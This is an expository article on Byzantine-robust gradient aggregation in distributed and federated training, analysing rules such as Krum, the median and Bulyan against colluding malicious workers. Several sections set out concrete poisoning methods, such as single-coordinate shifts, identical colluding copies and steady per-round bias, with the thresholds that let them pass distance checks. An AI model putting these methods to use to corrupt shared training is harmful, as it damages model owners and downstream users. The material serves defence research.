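# The curse of dimensionality as an attack surface against robust gradient aggregation

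## What is robust gradient aggregation, and what can the attacker do?

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. Ordinarily, a central server averages the gradients the computers send. A robust method replaces the average with another rule, such as the median, so that a few false gradients have only a limited effect. The research area is called Byzantine machine learning, after the "Byzantine" faults of distributed computing, in which a broken or hostile machine may send anything.

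Robust aggregation is difficult because models are large. A gradient is a vector with one number for each model parameter, and the server uses it to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. Current models have millions to many billions of parameters, and each number in the gradient carries a little random noise. This noise adds up across the parameters, so honest gradients end up far from each other and from their average. A false gradient can therefore be as close to that average as an honest one and still push training off course, round after round.

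### Training with a server and n workers

Training searches for parameters θ, a vector of d numbers, that make a loss Q(θ) small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. In the distributed version that Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) set out in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, a trusted server sends the current θ to n workers. Worker i returns gᵢ, a noisy estimate of the true gradient ∇Q(θ), and the server takes the step

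θ_new = θ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step. Then the next round begins.

In a data centre, one organisation typically owns all the workers and gives each a random share of the same data, so honest gradients differ only by sampling noise. In federated learning, the workers are phones or hospitals that keep their data to themselves. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) describes a scheme in which the server picks a random subset of devices each round, and each chosen device runs several SGD steps on its own data and sends back the resulting parameters. Because local data differ, honest updates differ even without sampling noise. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that this heterogeneity helps an attacker, since the server can mistake a false gradient for an honest one from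 unusual data.

Researchers disagree a little on whether sending parameters and sending gradients pose the same problem. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the two as equivalent for the rules they study. Pillutla and colleagues call them irreconcilably different. Both positions make sense, because after one local step the parameters are θ − γgᵢ, a shifted and rescaled gradient, whereas after many steps they mix gradients from different points. The geometry of aggregation is the same either way, because the server has n vectors and must output one.

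A single bad worker controls the plain average completely. Suppose four honest workers send the two-number gradients (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 0) and (5, 4). They sum to (8, 8) and average (2, 2). A fifth worker wants the server to step in exactly the opposite direction, (−2, −2). It sends (−18, −18), and the server computes

((8, 8) + (−18, −18)) / 5 = (−2, −2).

The trick works for any target and any number of honest workers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, which covers the averaging schemes in use at the time.

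### What the attacker may do

In the standard threat model, the attacker controls f of the n workers, a fraction ε = f/n. The server may know an upper bound on f but not which workers are bad. The f workers collude, and each may send any vector. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes this attacker as omniscient but not omnipotent. The attacker can read the server's code and memory, and it chooses its gradients after all the honest ones have arrived. It cannot alter the server, impersonate another worker or delay anyone's messages.

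Assuming such full knowledge favors the attacker and is rather unrealistic in federated learning. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the assumption to estimate an upper limit on the threat. Under partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the data and updates of the workers it controls, and *XFED* (2026) still makes the same distinction. Partial knowledge may hinder the attacker less than one would hope. When all workers draw on similar data, the attacker can compute honest gradients on its own machines and use them to estimate the average and spread of the other workers' gradients, as Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) did in *A Little Is Enough*. Separately, the attacker may know the aggregation rule, because a service provider may publish it to win trust. Fang and colleagues found that vectors crafted against one rule often also did some damage under other rules.

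Robust aggregation requires f < n/2. An attacker who controls half the workers or more can submit a group of gradients as large and as consistent as the honest group, and no rule can identify which group is honest. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that in federated learning the bound applies to the workers active in each round. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine and ten workers are drawn at random each round, the binomial formula gives a Byzantine share of half or more in about one round in 600. This will happen more than once in a training run of several thousand rounds, even though the overall Byzantine fraction is well below half.

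### Five rules and five vectors

An aggregation rule is a function F that turns g₁, …, gₙ into one update. The five basic rules are easiest to see on the small example above, with n = 5 and f = 1. If the fifth worker now sends (12, −8), the plain average moves to (4, 0).

The coordinate-wise median treats every parameter separately. For parameter k,

F_k = median of g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ.

In sorted order, the first coordinates are 0, 1, 2, 5, 12 and the second coordinates are −8, 0, 1, 3, 4, so the output is (2, 1). No worker sent that vector, because its two coordinates come from different workers.

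The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. In the form that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define, the server drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping f from each end gives

F_k = (sum of the n − 2f middle values) / (n − 2f).

Here that means averaging 1, 2 and 5 in the first coordinate and 0, 1 and 3 in the second, which gives about (2.67, 1.33). Papers use the name "trimmed mean" loosely. Baruch and colleagues list three variants, two of which keep the values nearest the median instead of removing equal numbers from both ends.

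The geometric median looks at whole vectors. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the inputs,

F = argmin over z of ‖z − g₁‖ + … + ‖z − gₙ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. No general formula gives it, so servers approximate it with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average with less weight on distant points. The example yields roughly (2.01, 0.91). Distances enter unsquared, and so an attacker gains little by going further out: multiplying the false vector by a thousand moves the output by less than 0.2.

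Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one of the submitted vectors. Each gets a score,

score(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors gⱼ nearest to gᵢ,

and the server outputs the vector with the lowest score. With two neighbours each, the honest vectors score 10, 15, 15 and 42, the false one scores 357, and the output is (0, 1). The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the score ran over all vectors, f − 1 colluding workers could send remote vectors that shift the centre of the whole set, and the last one could sit on that centre and win. Krum needs 2f + 2 < n.

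MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. In this example, with m = 4, it drops the false vector and returns (2, 2), the honest average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum, which wastes the work of all workers but one. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals training a model together, sets m = n − f, while *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) sets m = n − f − 2. Blanchard and colleagues had proposed a different version, which runs Krum, removes the vector it selected, and repeats. Their proof for it requires 2f + 2 < n − m, which m = n − f never satisfies.

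These rules also differ in how much computation and information they require. Krum compares every pair of vectors, so its computation grows like n²d, and it needs a value for f. The coordinate-wise median takes about nd operations and needs no such value, as *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes. In their plain form, all of these rules require the server to see the individual vectors. Many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only a combined result. Pillutla and colleagues worked around this by computing the geometric median through a few secure averages, but their method assumes that every device follows the protocol, so they exclude fully Byzantine devices.

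### Bias and the two kinds of variance

The natural measure of damage is the bias, the distance ‖F − ḡ‖ between the rule's output and the average ḡ of the n − f honest gradients. (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use a slightly different reference point, the average of all n vectors before the attacker replaced some.) The table gives the output and bias when the false vector is (12, −8), an obvious outlier, and when it is (0, 0), which looks harmless.

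| Rule | Output with (12, −8) | Bias | Output with (0, 0) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (4, 0) | 2.83 | (1.6, 1.6) | 0.57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.67, 1.33) | 0.94 | (1, 1.33) | 1.20 |
| Geometric median | (2.01, 0.91) | 1.09 | (0.86, 1.09) | 1.46 |
| Krum | (0, 1) | 2.24 | (0, 0) | 2.83 |
| MultiKrum, m = 4 | (2, 2) | 0 | (0.75, 1) | 1.60 |

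Every robust rule does worse against the modest vector than against the wild one. The vector (0, 0) lies 2.83 from the honest average, while the honest (5, 4) lies 3.61 away, so distance gives the server no grounds for suspicion. Krum selects the false vector outright and the model does not move at all that round. MultiKrum keeps it and throws out (5, 4). The plain average, which the wild vector wrecked, now has the smallest error in the table. (Krum's 2.24 in the other column is not really the attacker's doing. It is the price of relying on one noisy honest gradient.)

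Whether a given bias is large depends on how widely the honest gradients scatter, which can be measured in two ways. The first is the total variance, the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean. For the four honest vectors, whose mean is (2, 2), it is (5 + 2 + 4 + 13)/4 = 6, and its square root, about 2.45, is the total noise σ. The second is the largest directional variance, the greatest variance the vectors have when projected onto a line through the mean. Here it is about 4.8, on a line that rises to the right at about 37 degrees, because the vectors are most spread out in that direction. Along the perpendicular line, the variance is only 1.2.

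Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the honest gradients, the average of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ. The total variance is the trace of Σ, and the largest directional variance is its largest eigenvalue, also called the spectral norm. The effective dimension is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is about 1.2 for the stretched cloud and would be 2 for a round one.

In two dimensions, the total variance is at most twice the largest directional variance, but in a large model the gap can be much wider. If the noise is independent across d coordinates with standard deviation s in each, the largest directional variance is s² and the total variance is ds², so the total noise σ is s√d. For a million parameters, σ is 1,000s. A bias of 500s is then half the total noise but 500 times the noise in any one direction. Allouah and colleagues define the robustness coefficient κ as the worst-case squared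 bias divided by the total variance, whereas Choudhary and colleagues compare the bias with the square root of the largest directional variance. The same rule can therefore look independent of dimension in one paper and badly dependent on it in another without the papers contradicting each other. The notation can also confuse readers, because Blanchard and colleagues use σ for the noise per coordinate, while El Mhamdi and colleagues use it for the total noise.

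### The guarantee of 2017

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a property of the rule that would suffice for training to converge, whatever the attacker sent. They called it (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Write g for the true gradient and let the honest gradients be independent draws of a random vector G whose mean is g. A rule F has the property, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if for any f Byzantine vectors

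1. ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, and
2. for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖ whose orders add up to r.

Here E is the average over the random batches, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Condition 1 therefore means that the expected step goes downhill. Condition 2 keeps the output from occasionally being enormous, because steps that vary too much in length can ruin training even if they point downhill on average.

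Krum has this property if 2f + 2 < n and η·σ < ‖g‖, in which case sin α = η·σ/‖g‖. The factor η depends only on n and f:

η² = 2·( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ).

The proof uses the fact that if Krum selects a Byzantine vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest worker's. An honest vector has n − f − 2 neighbours, too few to include every other honest vector, so any Byzantine neighbours are no farther from it than some honest vector is. The distances between honest gradients therefore limit how far away the selected vector can be.

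But they limit it only loosely. With 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, η is about 19.6, so the guarantee requires the true gradient to be almost twenty times as long as the total noise in one worker's estimate. Larger batches help, since averaging b examples divides the noise by √b. If the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient, each worker needs a batch of 386. If the gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length and the noise stays the same, each worker needs a batch of nearly 39,000. The five-vector example is far outside the guarantee. If the true gradient is (2, 2), η·σ is about 10.4 and ‖g‖ is only 2.83, so Krum's selection of (0, 0) doesn't contradict any theorem.

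The shrinking gradient is also a problem in principle. The gradient goes to zero as training approaches any minimum, so the condition must then fail unless the noise vanishes as well. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this and interpreted their convergence result to mean that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", with ‖∇Q‖ no larger than about η·σ, and where the attacker can exploit the noise. Five years later, Farhadkhani and colleagues listed "vanishing variance" among the assumptions often violated in practice, and blamed such violations for the failure of these defences under attack.

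Even full convergence would not guarantee a good model. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, with many valleys, plateaus and saddle points where the gradient is zero or nearly so. Convergence proofs guarantee only that training reaches such a point, because finding the global minimum is intractable in general. Without an attacker this is usually enough, since ordinary training tends to end in one of many similarly good minima. El Mhamdi and colleagues argued that it is not enough when an attacker can influence where training ends, and that the 2017 rules can converge "as they were proven to, but to ineffectual models". They said explicitly that this did not contradict Krum's proof. Baruch and colleagues later wrote that the work had negated the proof, but the first reading is better, because the theorem still holds and does not cover the quality of the final model.

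Condition 1 does not limit errors at right angles to g. If the attacker makes the expected output equal g + u, where u is at right angles to g, then ⟨g + u, g⟩ = ‖g‖² however long u is. Only condition 2 limits u, and its bound depends on the moments of G, which include the noise, since E‖G‖² = ‖g‖² + σ². A sideways push comparable to σ can therefore satisfy both conditions in every round. In a model with d parameters, there are d − 1 independent directions for such a push, and σ grows like √d.

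## Why is there so much room near the median in high dimension?

A push of length σ = s√d can go unnoticed because honest gradients are ordinarily about that far from the true gradient. An honest gradient is gᵢ = g + zᵢ, where g is the true gradient and zᵢ is noise with standard deviation s in each of d independent coordinates. The squared length of zᵢ averages s²d and varies little relative to that average, because it is a sum of d independent terms. If the noise is Gaussian, the length of zᵢ typically differs from s√d by only about 0.7s, whether d is a thousand or a billion. Honest gradients therefore form a thin shell around g, and the space inside the shell is empty. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*, a chapter of mathematics lecture notes, describes the same effect in a solid ball, where nearly all the volume lies just under the surface. The average of the honest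 gradients lies in the empty space, close to g, and so do their coordinate-wise and geometric medians.

The squared distance between two honest gradients is

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ‖zᵢ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖² − 2⟨zᵢ, zⱼ⟩ ≈ 2s²d.

The inner product of two honest noise vectors is negligible because its d terms average zero and mostly cancel. Its size is around s²√d, much smaller than each vector's squared length of about s²d when d is large. The two vectors are therefore nearly at right angles, and two honest gradients lie about s√(2d) apart.

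Now suppose that the attacker sends the honest average plus a shift b. The noise in an honest gradient is almost at right angles to b as well, since it has length s√d but a standard deviation of only s along any one direction. By Pythagoras,

‖(ḡ + b) − gᵢ‖² ≈ s²d + ‖b‖².

This is at most 2s²d as long as ‖b‖ ≤ s√d. Up to that limit, the false vector is no farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another. The attacker can shift the vector this far because a vector exactly at the average is closer to every honest gradient than any other honest gradient is.

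*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) illustrates the three-dimensional case. Two honest vectors disagree within a plane, and the false vector can move out of the plane along the third direction by about √3 times the honest disagreement. In d dimensions, the factor is √d.

### A model with a million parameters

Suppose a model has d = 1,000,000 parameters, n = 100 workers of whom f = 20 are Byzantine, noise of s = 0.001 per coordinate, and a true gradient of length 0.1. The noise in one worker's gradient then has length 1, ten times the length of the true gradient.

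| Distance | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gradient to true gradient | s√d | 1.000 |
| Honest gradient to honest gradient | s√(2d) | 1.414 |
| False vector with a shift of 0.5 to honest gradient | √(s²d + 0.25) | 1.118 |
| False vector with a shift of 1 to honest gradient | √(s²d + 1) | 1.414 |
| False vector with a shift of 1.1 to honest gradient | √(s²d + 1.21) | 1.487 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that distances become "almost meaningless" in high dimension, which is a little too strong. The distance between two honest gradients varies by only about 0.001, so a shift of 1.1 puts the false vector roughly 70 standard deviations too far out, and a server could safely reject it. Below a shift of 1, however, the server has no reason to suspect the false vector based on distance, and at 0.5 the false vector looks more typical than any honest one.

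The server also cannot tell from a distance whether two gradients differ a little in every coordinate or a great deal in one, which was the starting point of the 2018 attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues. The attacker can put the whole shift of length 1 into a single parameter, moving it by 1,000 standard deviations, or move all million parameters by one standard deviation each, as Baruch and colleagues did with still smaller shifts. Between these extremes, the attacker can move k parameters by √(d/k) standard deviations each, for example 10,000 parameters by ten. In a model with 2³⁰ parameters, a size that Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, consider typical of modern networks, the attacker can move a single parameter by about 33,000 standard deviations.

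If the attacker wants to reverse training, it can choose b = −10g, which has length 1 and moves a typical coordinate by one standard deviation. Each false vector is then roughly −9g. If the rule selects one of them, as Krum may, the model takes a step nine times as long as the true gradient in the opposite direction. Krum's guarantee does not apply here, because it would need a gradient longer than about 36. Averaging shortens the step but still leaves it reversed. If all 100 vectors pass a distance check and the server averages them, the false fifth shifts the average by 0.2 in the direction of b, and the result is g − 2g = −g, plus some noise.

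Statisticians have analysed this kind of checking. The algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins by computing all pairwise distances and discarding any point that is too far from too many others. The cut-off has to be of order √d, or honest points would go too, and the paper uses the step only to remove extreme outliers before the real work starts. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) works out what happens if the server stops there. Drop every point more than 2√d from the centre, in units of s, and average the rest. If the outliers sit at distance √d, the error is still of order

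√(d/n) + ε√d.

In the example, these terms are 0.1 and 0.2. With a hundred times as many workers and the same Byzantine fraction, the first term falls to 0.01 and the second stays at 0.2.

The second term requires the false vectors to be shifted in the same direction. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers at distance √d in random directions may be impossible to distinguish from honest points but do little harm, because their errors mostly cancel. Twenty shifts of length 1 in random directions move the average of 100 vectors by about 0.045, while twenty identical shifts move it by 0.2. Identical shifts also create unusual variance along b. Spectral filtering relies on this variance, which individual distances do not reveal.

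### Noise averages out, but a steady shift does not

In the example, an honest gradient and a false one at the limit both have an error of length 1. SGD still works well with honest gradients this noisy, partly because very little of their error lies along the true gradient. The component in that direction is about 0.001, a hundredth of the true gradient's length. A single honest gradient lies about 84 degrees from the true one, so it points only slightly downhill, but it does so reliably. The attacker, however, can point its entire error uphill.

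The other reason is that an attacker can repeat the same b every round. Honest noise points in a new direction each round, so its sum over T rounds grows only like √T, while the sum of a fixed b grows like T. The table gives the lengths of these sums when the server uses one worker's vector per round, before multiplying by the learning rate and assuming the true gradient stays the same.

| Rounds | True gradient | Honest noise | Attacker's shift |
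|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

In real training the gradient changes as the model moves, and the true gradient and the rule's error can cancel out. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a case with one parameter x and the loss μx²/2, where μ is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. In the simplest version, a rule with robustness coefficient κ returns a gradient that is off by √κ·σ/2 on average, always in the same direction. The returned gradient is then, on average, the gradient of another parabola with its minimum at x = √κ·σ/(2μ), so training still converges, but to that point instead of x = 0.

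The same thing happens in the million-parameter example if the rule returns ḡ + b, where b is a fixed vector of length 1. Training settles only where the true gradient equals −b, and so has length 1. If the loss is a round quadratic bowl, the excess loss above the minimum grows with the square of the gradient's length. The attacker would then drive the model from a point where the gradient has length 0.1 to one where the excess loss is a hundred times as large, and hold it there.

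*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a general form of this result for gradient descent on losses with curvature of at least μ everywhere. Its bound on the final excess loss has two parts. The first shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The second, in the simplest case, is κG²/μ, where G² bounds the total variance of the honest gradients. More training does not reduce this second part, and a smaller learning rate, the usual remedy for noisy gradients, does not remove it. The paper also cites a lower bound on the excess loss of G²/(8μ)·f/(n − 2f), which holds for every distributed algorithm.

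Random errors can even be useful. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention reports that noise speeds up learning by helping the model escape poor local minima, and they conclude that a weak attacker who sends more or less random vectors may help training. The harm depends on whether the errors keep the same direction across rounds, so limiting the bias in each round is only a partial defence. Lee and colleagues, whose aggregator provides such a limit, warn that an attack could move each update very little and still reach its goal over the whole run.

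### When the noise is unequal

So far every direction has had the same noise. If some directions are noisier than others, the distances depend only on the total variance, tr Σ, where Σ is now the covariance of the distribution that the gradients come from. Honest gradients lie about √(tr Σ) from the true gradient and √(2·tr Σ) apart, and the permitted shift is √(tr Σ). With λ for the largest directional variance and r = tr Σ/λ for the effective dimension, that limit is

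√(tr Σ) = √r · √λ.

The attacker can move a vector by √r times the standard deviation in the noisiest direction. When the noise is equal in every direction, r equals d and the factor is √d, as before.

√λ is a sensible baseline because the error a good rule could achieve scales with it. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that if the server knows only that no direction has variance above λ, no rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(ελ). Any error beyond that order is avoidable in principle. So √r, not √d, indicates roughly how much worse a distance test does than the best possible rule.

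Suppose the total variance in the example is still 1, but 100 directions hold half of it and the other 999,900 share the rest. The largest directional variance is then 0.005 and the effective dimension is 200, although the model still has a million parameters. The permitted shift still has length 1, which is 14 standard deviations in one of the noisy directions but about 1,400 in one of the quiet ones. A low effective dimension therefore reduces the best alternative's advantage over the distance test, but doesn't make the test any safer. The effective dimension for a real network has to be measured.

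Unequal noise thickens the shell. With an effective dimension of 200, the distance from an honest gradient to the true one varies by about 0.035 instead of 0.0007, so a server must set a looser cut-off. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, there is no shell at all. Between these extremes, the Gaussian calculation can remain accurate even when d is enormous. *Effective-dimension bounds in the central limit theorem for centered Euclidean balls* (Naumov, Samsonov and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for the length of a sum of m independent random vectors. Under conditions that include a spread over at least about six comparable directions, the distribution of this length differs from the Gaussian one by at most a constant times r/m, where r is the effective dimension, and the bound does not involve the number of coordinates. A worker's gradient is such a sum, with m the batch size,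 so the approximation is good when the batch is much larger than the effective dimension.

Privacy protection can raise the effective dimension again. Under local differential privacy, each worker adds random noise to its gradient, usually of the same size in every direction, so that the server cannot reconstruct its data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that the total variance typically grows with the dimension, whereas the largest directional variance does not. If the workers in the unequal example add noise of 0.001 per coordinate, the total variance doubles and the permitted shift rises from 1 to 1.41, while the largest directional variance rises by only 0.02%.

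### Other curses of dimensionality

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" usually refers to the exponential growth of volume with dimension, which is what the mathematician Bellman coined it for, according to *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*. A hundred points cover the unit interval at a spacing of 0.01, but covering a five-dimensional cube as densely takes 10¹⁰ points. The attacker's room grows much more slowly with the dimension d, like √d. It also depends on the concentration of random lengths around a fixed value, which the same notes list among the "blessings" of dimensionality because it makes random quantities predictable.

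A second meaning concerns sample size. Even without an attacker, the average of n gradients is off by about s√(d/n), and more workers reduce this error. Learning the shape of the noise is harder. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) reports that for Gaussian data, the relative error of an estimated covariance matrix depends on r/n, the effective dimension divided by the number of samples. In the running example, with 80 honest workers, this ratio is 12,500. Eighty vectors vary in at most 79 directions, so their total variance of 1 is spread over those, about 0.0125 in each, while the true variance in each direction is 0.000001. An effective dimension computed from the received gradients alone would be at most 79, however large the model. The theorems on robust estimation assume far more data. Diakonikolas and Kane require on the order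 of d/ε² samples for Gaussian-like noise, which here would mean 25 million workers.

A third problem is computing time. The server can look for colluding vectors by finding the direction of greatest variance, but Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the best exact methods take on the order of d³ operations per round, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. More computation can reduce the bias. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that estimates the mean along about 2^(cd) directions, for a constant c, and combines the results. Given enough samples, its error for Gaussian noise is of order εs, with no factor of √d, but its running time grows exponentially with the dimension.

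## How does one altered coordinate pass a distance test?

A distance test limits only the total disagreement between two gradients, so an attacker can put all of it into one coordinate. In the 2018 attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues, the attacker averages the honest gradients each round and adds a number c to a single coordinate:

B = ḡ + c·e, where e = (0, …, 0, 1, 0, …, 0).

All f Byzantine workers send B, with c as large as possible while the aggregation rule still selects B. In a model with a million parameters, B equals the honest average in 999,999 of them, so the error in the last one can be large.

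The attacker can estimate ḡ from its own data, and finding the best c takes fairly little computation. The squared distance from B to an honest gradient is quadratic in c, so the pairwise distances that the server computes anyway are enough, and they take about 10¹³ operations for 100 workers and a billion parameters. For the same setting, El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated in their 2019 paper that a general search by regression for a harmful vector that passes the test would take about 10²⁰ operations per round, which would stop most attackers.

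### The leeway in different norms

Changing the way the server measures distance changes the leeway. The ℓp norm of a vector x is

‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The p-norm is ordinary length when p = 2 and the sum of the coordinates' absolute values when p = 1. As p grows, the largest coordinate has more influence on the norm, and the infinity norm is the largest absolute value.

Suppose two honest gradients typically differ by δ in each coordinate. Their ℓp distance is then about d^(1/p)·δ. Each differs from the honest average by only about δ/√2 per coordinate, so the distance from B to an honest gradient is about

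(cᵖ + d·(δ/√2)ᵖ)^(1/p).

B is no farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another as long as

c < [(1 − 2^(−p/2))·d]^(1/p) · δ.

The leeway therefore grows like d^(1/p). This is a rough estimate from El Mhamdi and colleagues. For p = 2 with Gaussian noise, it gives 0.8·s√d, while the exact limit is s√d. The table shows the exact Gaussian limits for a million parameters with equal noise.

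| Norm | Growth with d | Largest shift of one coordinate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | d | 330,000 |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1,000 |
| ℓ4 | d^(1/4) | 55 |
| ℓ10 | d^(1/10) | 11 |
| infinity | almost none | 7 |

The infinity norm is open to a different attack because it depends only on the largest coordinate. With a million coordinates, two honest gradients differ by about 7s in the coordinate where they are furthest apart, while an honest gradient differs from the average by just under 5s in the coordinate where it is furthest from it. The attacker can use this gap in every coordinate at once by replacing e with (1, 1, …, 1) and shifting each coordinate by about 2.2s. In the running example, this shift has a Euclidean length of 2.2, more than twice what the Euclidean test would have allowed.

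### Identical copies

Krum applies no cut-off to distances. It ranks the vectors, and this gives colluding workers an extra advantage, because identical copies of B lie at distance zero from one another. Suppose n = 2f + 3, the smallest number of workers Krum accepts. Krum then sums the distances to f + 1 neighbours. B has f − 1 copies, so only two distances to honest gradients enter its score, whereas an honest gradient has f + 1 of them. B wins if

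2(c² + σ²) < (f + 1)·2σ², that is, c < √f·σ.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also tested the medoid, which they call GeoMed. It is the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. For GeoMed, the extra factor grows like f instead of √f. The advantage shrinks with fewer Byzantine workers. In the running example, the limit for Krum is 1.28σ when 20 of the 100 workers are Byzantine.

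Any rule that returns one of the submitted vectors has a related weakness, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* identified independently in 2018. In its threat model, the attacker may corrupt different coordinates in different workers' vectors. Every vector can then contain a bad value, leaving the rule with no safe vector to return.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues tried the attack on two image-recognition tasks. For MNIST (handwritten digits) they trained a small network with about 80,000 parameters, using 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) they trained a convolutional network with about a million parameters, using 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers.

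On MNIST the attacker stopped after 50 epochs (in this paper, an epoch is one round, not a pass through the data). Under both Krum and the medoid, the model was still useless at epoch 1,000, after 950 rounds without an attack. The estimate above suggests why such a short attack was enough. With 80,000 parameters, √d is about 283, and 27 colluding workers raise Krum's limit by a factor of 5.2. If the noise is equal in every parameter, one round can push a single parameter by nearly 1,500 standard deviations. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to such pushes moving the model into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches, where it finds only poor solutions.

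On CIFAR-10 the attack never stopped. At epoch 1,000 Krum's accuracy was 33% lower than without an attack, and the medoid had produced no useful model. The medoid's worse result fits the geometry, since with 18 copies the limit is about 4σ for Krum and 9σ for the medoid.

A third rule, which the paper calls Brute and later papers call minimum-diameter averaging, preserved the accuracy in both experiments. It examines every subset of n − f vectors and averages the one whose two most distant members are closest together. The comparison was not quite fair because Brute ran with only 11 workers and with larger batches, which reduce the noise that hides the attack. Brute could not have run with 57 workers because it would have had to compare about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets, which would take more than five months per round at a billion subsets a second.

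Brute's resistance also depended on the learning rate, which scales the attacker's contribution to each update as well as the honest one. All three rules failed on CIFAR-10 when the initial learning rate was 0.5 instead of 0.1. They also failed on MNIST when they used the infinity norm and the attacker shifted every coordinate.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a defence, Bulyan, named after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It combines a distance test with a check on each coordinate:

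1. Run a rule such as Krum, move the vector it selects into a selection set, and repeat on the remaining vectors until the set holds n − 2f.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values nearest to it.

With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the first stage selects 60 vectors. In each coordinate, the second stage drops 40 of the 60 values and averages the other 20. This stops the single-coordinate attack. Even if the first stage selects all 20 copies of B, the server drops their values in the attacked coordinate because they lie a thousand standard deviations out.

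Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates a Byzantine share of just under a quarter, compared with just under half for Krum. The bound is supposed to leave Krum at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from each time, but only 2f + 1 remain before the last selection. Krum then sums only f − 1 distances for each vector. If f of the remaining vectors are identical false ones, each of them scores zero, and Krum selects one however far it lies from the honest vectors. The second stage can still drop that vector's extreme values, so the error does little harm. Later versions, such as the one in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), avoid it by selecting n − 2f − 2 vectors and averaging n − 4f − 2 values.

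The server can compute the pairwise distances once and reuse them each time it repeats Krum, so the computation stays of order n²d. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) measured the overhead relative to ordinary TensorFlow in a working system without attackers. It was 19% for MultiKrum and 43% for Bulyan on top of MultiKrum.

The 2018 experiments with Bulyan used 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers. On MNIST with an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and the medoid failed again, although the attacker now controlled only about a quarter of the workers. At a rate of 0.2 they withstood the attack but learned needlessly slowly. Bulyan, which was designed to stop this attack, matched the average of the honest gradients on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was the only one of the three rules that the attack did not affect. With no attackers, it lost little speed once each worker used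 batches of about 24 images on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10. El Mhamdi and colleagues did not test Bulyan against an attack designed specifically for it.

### The bound on each coordinate

The main theorem bounds the average distance between each coordinate of Bulyan's output and the same coordinate in any honest gradient by O(σ/√d). This bound holds because honest vectors form a majority of the selection, so the median of each coordinate lies within the range of honest values. A false value survives the second stage only if it is at least as near to the median as the 2f values the server drops. At most f − 1 of those can be false, so at least f + 1 honest values lie as far from the median or farther.

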